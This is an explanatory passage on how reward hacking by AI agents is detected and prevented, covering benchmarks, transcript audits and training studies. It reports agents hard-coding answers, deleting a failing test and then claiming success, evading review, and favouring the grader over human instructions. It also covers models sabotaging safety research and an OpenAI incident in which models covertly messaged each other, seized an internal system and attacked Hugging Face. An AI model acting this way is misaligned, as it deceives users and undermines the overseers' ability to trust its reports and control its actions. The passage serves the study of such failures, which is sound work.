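Reading transcripts is supposed to catch whatever the measured rates miss, and it works well on short, clear cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. It compared a language-model judge, a check for edited test files and a set of hidden tests against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

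Reward hacking is harder to catch in longer transcripts. In October 2026, researchers at Meta released HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts of agents doing AI research. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* ("Meta AI launches the HackBench benchmark"), reports that the agent had really cheated in 41 transcripts. In the other 128, the researchers inserted a hack and changed the later output to match. The median transcript has over a million characters, and the average one has 264 commands, usually only one of which is part of the hack. A model has to identify the offending command, not just whether the agent cheated.

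The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged commands that really are hacks) with recall R (the share of hacks that the model finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude Opus 5 did best, with 64.88 out of 100. A model would get that score if it found about 65% of the hacks and about 65% of its flags were right. Meta's own Muse Wonder got 61.47, and the other models all scored below 53. Some flagged many innocent commands, while others raised few false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

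Much of the difficulty comes from how rare hacks are. Suppose a monitor catches every hack and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent commands. In a transcript with 264 commands and one hack, it raises 2.6 false alarms on average, so only about one flag in four is correct. Someone who understands the research task then has to check every flag.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. When peralice's graders reported that Fable 5.2 had cheated, peralice skimmed the transcripts, found the model's account convincing and suspected a bug in the graders. A closer look showed that the graders were right. The numbers in Fable 5.2's description of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to matter. HackBench and *EvilGenie* can't show how often human reviewers are fooled, because both use human review to check the answers. Efroni's planted shortcuts avoid this problem because a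 program records whether the model took one.

Asking the model whether it cheated is not a good substitute, because models in AISI's experiments did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of this may be genuine misunderstanding. The model's written reasoning is more useful but incomplete. Thaman's paper reports that 72% of hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the cheating, and that some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AIAIAI.FYI reports that in December 2026 the institute warned UK policymakers that monitoring of AI models was advancing too slowly compared with the models themselves.

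A combination of methods still works. Kouremetis had a language model audit every transcript, then ran a program that searched for patterns the model might have missed, such as the name of the competition in a web search. The language model looked again wherever the two disagreed, and a person settled the remaining cases. The audit found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under the first prompt. Without those runs, the models' average success rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1%. An earlier audit of the same benchmark had found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs, and one by the US standards institute NIST had found it in 0.3% of logs. Those earlier figures alone would have made the problem look trivial, but the models and tools may have differed between audits, so better detection may not explain the whole gap.

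AISI expects its methods of catching cheating to become less effective as models improve. It combines a language-model monitor with manual review of its published results. To the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated those results, but it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

### Cheating in ordinary use

Sessions from real work offer a check on the honeypot results, because a user who wants a bug fixed isn't running a test. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang and colleagues at the research group Transluce (2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. They found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 170 sessions (around 2%), and severe cases of evading review in about as many.

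In one session, an agent had to update a set of software tests. It removed one that it couldn't get to pass, then reported that it had converted the tests. It mentioned the removal in its written reasoning, where a reader would have caught it, but not in its summary.

These sessions show that the behaviour also occurs outside artificial tests. At a rate of 2%, a person who uses such an agent ten times a day would encounter a severe case of misreported success about once a week. The sessions date from before August 2026, so they don't show whether the newest models are better.

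The most serious known failure of detection happened at OpenAI. According to Rogero, the company's models spent more than two months during training exploiting an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain control of it. OpenAI didn't know until the system crashed in early July 2026. It removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued the training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate, and then attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents were involved in the incident and sent more than 70,000 messages. Recognising 70,000 unauthorised messages as a problem shouldn't take subtle judgement, so presumably nobody was looking in the right place.

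Even a harmless and very visible fault can spread before anyone finds its cause. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins. In Rogero's account, OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models. Users could see the goblins, but a fault such as slightly higher scores for overconfident answers would be much harder to notice.

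### Hacks that training rewards

A hack that escapes detection during training does more harm than one in a test, because training makes the model more likely to repeat it. NIST gives this as the reason developers must design training tasks carefully. There is some evidence that models learn something more general than the individual trick. Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the model o3 a set of beliefs about what users, developers and the grader wanted, then tested it on cases where human instructions and the grader conflicted. o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as training went on.

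In a 2025 study by Anthropic, which Rogero also summarises, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. An evaluator who tested such a model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. This resembles Byrnes's fear that training could remove the warning signs, though he was thinking of much more capable agents.

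Anthropic found that it helped to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method known as *inoculation prompting*. The model then hacks with permission, so training doesn't teach it to break rules, and developers can still see where their rewards are weak. Nobody fully understands why this works, later research has found gaps in it, and Anthropic recommends it only alongside other protections. The cybersecurity prompts, by contrast, help by forbidding cheating when the model is in use.

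Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning is riskier. It can teach the model to keep hacking without revealing it in its reasoning, and developers then lose one of their better ways of detecting it.

The best-supported remedy is to remove the shortcut, as experienced environment builders already do. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environments cut the rate of exploits by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to about 0.8%, without making the models worse at the tasks. This remedy doesn't depend on the model's honesty or on whether it recognises a test. But someone first has to know that the shortcut exists, and a strong model may look for another. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked its coding agents from retrieving published solutions, the agents tried to get round the block with other commands.
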